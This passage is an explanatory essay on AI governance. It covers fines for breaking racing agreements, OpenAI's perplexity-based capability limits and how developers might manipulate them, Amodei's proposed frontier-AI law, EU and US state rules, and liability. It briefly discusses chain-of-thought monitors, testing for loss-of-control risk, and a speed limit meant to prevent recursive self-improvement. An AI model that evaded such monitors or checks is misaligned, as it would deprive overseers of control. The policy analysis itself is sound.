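If a company breaks the agreement, the others can start racing again. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this threat deters cheating if companies notice it soon enough. But a renewed race endangers the public as well as the company that cheated. A large enough fine deters cheating without that danger. If a company gains $500 million by cheating and inspectors catch half of all cheats, the fine has to exceed $1 billion to make cheating unprofitable. Competitors that agreed to fine one another would strengthen any antitrust case against themselves, which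 is another reason to let a government impose the penalty.

### Perplexity as a common measure

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits based on perplexity and other measurements of progress. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it did not see in training. The model gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 25% would score 1.39, and one that always gave it 50% would score 0.69, so a lower score means better predictions.

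OpenAI calculated its figures on its own internal code. The table shows them as the geometric average of the probabilities that a model gave to the right tokens. This conversion assumes that OpenAI used natural logarithms, as researchers usually do.

| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Abilities OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
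| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| Model that solved open mathematical problems | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
| Next stage | 0.68 to 0.7 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

Pachocki argues that small improvements in this score have brought large new abilities that nobody predicted, and he expects more at the next stage. He suggests that developers could pass the first limit once they had, for example, a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of danger in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. But Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should apply.

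Scores from different companies are hard to compare because each company's tokeniser divides text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) observes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. This makes each token easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would seem closer to a limit than equally good models from OpenAI.

For example, suppose two companies' models are equally good at predicting a passage of 1,000 characters, and the values of −ln p add up to 200 for each. If the first company divides the passage into 250 tokens and the second divides it into 300, the first model scores 0.80 and the second scores 0.67. A limit of 0.7 would stop only the second company, although its model is no better. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead gives both models 0.2.

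OpenAI researchers replied that they could easily adjust for this difference. Mowshowitz quotes Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, similarly suggesting bits per byte, a measure that doesn't depend on the tokeniser. Microsoft has already published one comparable score, because it uses OpenAI's tokeniser and had permission to use OpenAI's test data. Its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

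Even with a common unit, companies would need to test their models on the same text. A model trained on a lot of similar code will predict OpenAI's code better without being more capable in general. An independent body could keep a varied collection of secret texts and run the tests itself, but it would have to keep them from leaking into anyone's training data.

A larger weakness is that perplexity measures only the pre-trained model. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes models much more capable without improving this score. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's graph shows GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 at similar levels, although they came out almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress in those years.

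Companies might also manipulate the score. Zach Stein-Perlman argued in reply to Davidmanheim that a developer could easily make its model's perplexity worse while hardly reducing the abilities it cared about. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to manipulate than most alternatives but agrees that limiting pre-training alone is not enough. Stein-Perlman also warned that researchers would keep discovering better training methods while they waited below the limit. He expects the American companies would suddenly abandon pacing if China stole those methods. He prefers caps on computing power or compulsory delays before deployment.

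The scores are more useful as a warning than as the only limit. Outsiders could see from a sudden improvement at one company that its progress had sped up, even if they couldn't compare it with anyone else's. Mowshowitz wants every frontier developer to publish such figures. He thinks securities law may prevent Anthropic from doing so before 14 December, when the "quiet period" after its share sale ends. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* raises the question of whether rivals and the developers of downloadable models would accept any limit.

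### Amodei's proposals for a law

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei proposed making precautions compulsory. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the law would cover only frontier companies, and that Amodei doesn't consider voluntary promises enough because a single company that ignored them could endanger the public. His outline has five principles:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks when they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as when they release it. They would also have to report serious incidents.
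- **Testing and audits.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. Authorities could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, under a system modelled on bank supervision.
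- **A speed limit.** Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
- **Pacing.** Authorities could block models above certain levels of capability unless their safeguards had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power but gives no values for the levels.

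The speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successor without human involvement. If every developer has to wait 60 days, a company with a 45-day lead can obey the rule and keep that lead. The delay could still be substantial. If a company finished such a model every three months, its capability researchers would be without the newest one about two-thirds of the time under a 60-day rule, and almost always under a 90-day rule. The company could sell the model during the wait, unless the testing rules prevented this.

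Giving a regulator the power to block a launch addresses competition for customers more directly. A company gains nothing by skipping tests to finish first if it can't sell its model until the regulator has the results. This works only if the regulator can detect a secret launch or a falsified test, and if the law covers every rival that could take the company's customers.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. One objection is that they would protect the leading companies. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who argues that the leaders would write rules that only companies with large legal departments could afford to follow. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, claims that the outside evaluators would come from a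 network of organisations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic.

Like OpenAI's 2023 proposal, the law would exempt smaller companies but not one about to catch up with the leaders. A government could reduce the burden on such a company by charging for tests in proportion to revenue. To limit conflicts of interest, the law could bar evaluators from owning shares in any AI developer, much as financial auditors usually may not own shares in the companies they audit. A public agency could also pay the evaluators from a levy on all frontier developers, so that no evaluator relied on income from a company it assessed.

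Le Pogam's other objection concerns the regulator, which he calls the plan's single point of failure. He says Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could switch it off. An official might block a model for political reasons, or because a rival had lobbied for the block. Amodei would let authorities block a model only through a clearly defined procedure, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026). A company could then argue in court that the agency had broken the rules, but if it won after six months, it would still have lost six months of sales. Short deadlines for the agency's decisions would make such a loss less likely.

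Compulsory delays also deprive people of useful models. When one company waits, its customers can often buy something similar from a rival, but when every company has to wait, they can't. If a new model could help doctors treat patients or programmers fix security flaws, the public would lose more from a common rule than from one company's decision to wait. Altman accepted in September that safety measures slow progress, but said pacing would be "well worth this cost", according to Free Press Journal. Regulators could reduce the loss by letting hospitals or security specialists use a model while testing continues.

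Foreign developers might ignore the rules. After Amodei's first essay on pacing, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to hold China back. Amodei wants the United States to restrict exports of AI chips and China's remote access to data centres, so that American companies have time to be careful.

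How much time this might give them depends on the size of the American lead. Amodei estimates that the best American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of China's. If common rules slowed American progress by a quarter and Chinese developers kept up their pace, the lead would shrink by three months a year and last two to four years. It might last longer, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and would have less to learn from. But if they published the weights of a dangerous model, American officials could not withdraw it.

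Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that some safety experts doubt the plan is strong enough to stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. A ban would remove the prize that companies are racing for, but officials would still have to define superintelligence and detect attempts to build it.

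### Limits that nobody enforces

Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's essay. Their proposal calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise over time, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI considers perplexity, combined with other tests, the most promising basis for the thresholds.

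OpenAI's proposal is more specific than Amodei's about what to measure, but it does not specify who would set the thresholds, check the measurements or punish a company that exceeds them. Altman described it as a "high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot. Until somebody supplies those details, a careful company that stopped at a threshold could still lose customers to one that carried on.

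According to Stanciuc, Altman has also said that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. That position is hard to reconcile with the competitor clause that OpenAI added to its safety framework in 2025. The two companies' proposals could work together, since a regulator of the kind Amodei wants could use OpenAI's measure as one of several tests.

### Rules that already exist

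The earlier example of the extra week of testing gives a rough way to compare existing rules. The company was $40 million better off releasing its model immediately, so a fine would remove this advantage only if its amount, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeded $40 million.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence does not create such a penalty. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it in September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor's criticism might embarrass a company or worry its business customers, which could be enough to prevent obvious neglect, but a company willing to accept the embarrassment would still keep the $40 million.

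The European Union has much stronger powers. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $40 billion could be fined up to $1.2 billion, so a one-in-30 chance of the maximum fine would cancel the $40 million advantage.

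These rules also cover American and Chinese companies that offer models in Europe, and they make no general exception for downloadable models at this level. But the law does not set a minimum testing period, so the Commission would have to prove that a shorter test was inadequate. A developer could also launch first in the United States and enter Europe later. The EU can take away much of the profit from a careless launch in Europe, but it has less influence over a company that earns most of its money elsewhere.

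California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. A company that broke its promise to run the extra week of tests might pay $1 million and still be $39 million better off, although a proven violation could also hurt it in later lawsuits. The law may discourage companies from promising much, because each company writes its own framework and takes on more legal risk if it promises thorough tests.

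New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires safety plans and incident reports. Its fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, still far too little to offset the $40 million. Illinois also has a frontier-safety law, and the House package of AI bills would replace all three states' laws with federal rules. A national rule with large fines would help careful companies more than several state laws with small ones, but a weak national rule could leave careful companies worse off by removing the states' existing requirements.

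Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees on frontier models, but would let Congress override the states on ordinary matters such as labelling AI-generated content.

### Liability and the courts

Liability can discourage careless releases without requiring an official to approve each launch. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* proposes relying mainly on the common law, the rules that judges develop from case to case. Frontier developers would have to disclose how they test and reduce risks, and states could not pass certain kinds of AI law for three years. Under this plan, no regulator could favour the leading companies by blocking a newcomer. But courts usually award damages after the harm has happened, and a large enough catastrophe would cause more damage than any developer could pay for.

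Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability. He writes, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, that companies should pay for harm they cause when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", even if they have complied with AI legislation. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own, because it does not align companies' incentives closely enough with the public's.

Common standards could make liability more effective. To decide whether a company took reasonable care, American courts often consider what others in its industry do, although they can find that a whole industry has been careless. A company that tested a system for only a week would have difficulty defending itself if every other developer tested for a month. If competition had led them all to cut their tests to a week, the company could argue that this was normal, which could weaken liability as a restraint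 on such cuts.

Some plaintiffs want courts to stop dangerous development before it causes harm. In November 2026, nonprofit organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to halt their development of AI, a case that Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) mentions. If a court ordered all five to stop, none could use the delay to overtake the others, as rivals could if one developer paused alone. But the order would not bind foreign developers. In federal court, plaintiffs also have to show that they face a concrete and imminent injury, which is difficult when the feared catastrophe has never happened.

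California's suit targets only OpenAI. If the state won, OpenAI might have to spend more on safety or delay some products while its rivals carried on as before. Those rivals would also have a reason to become more careful if they expected California to sue them next, but until then they could try to win over OpenAI's customers.
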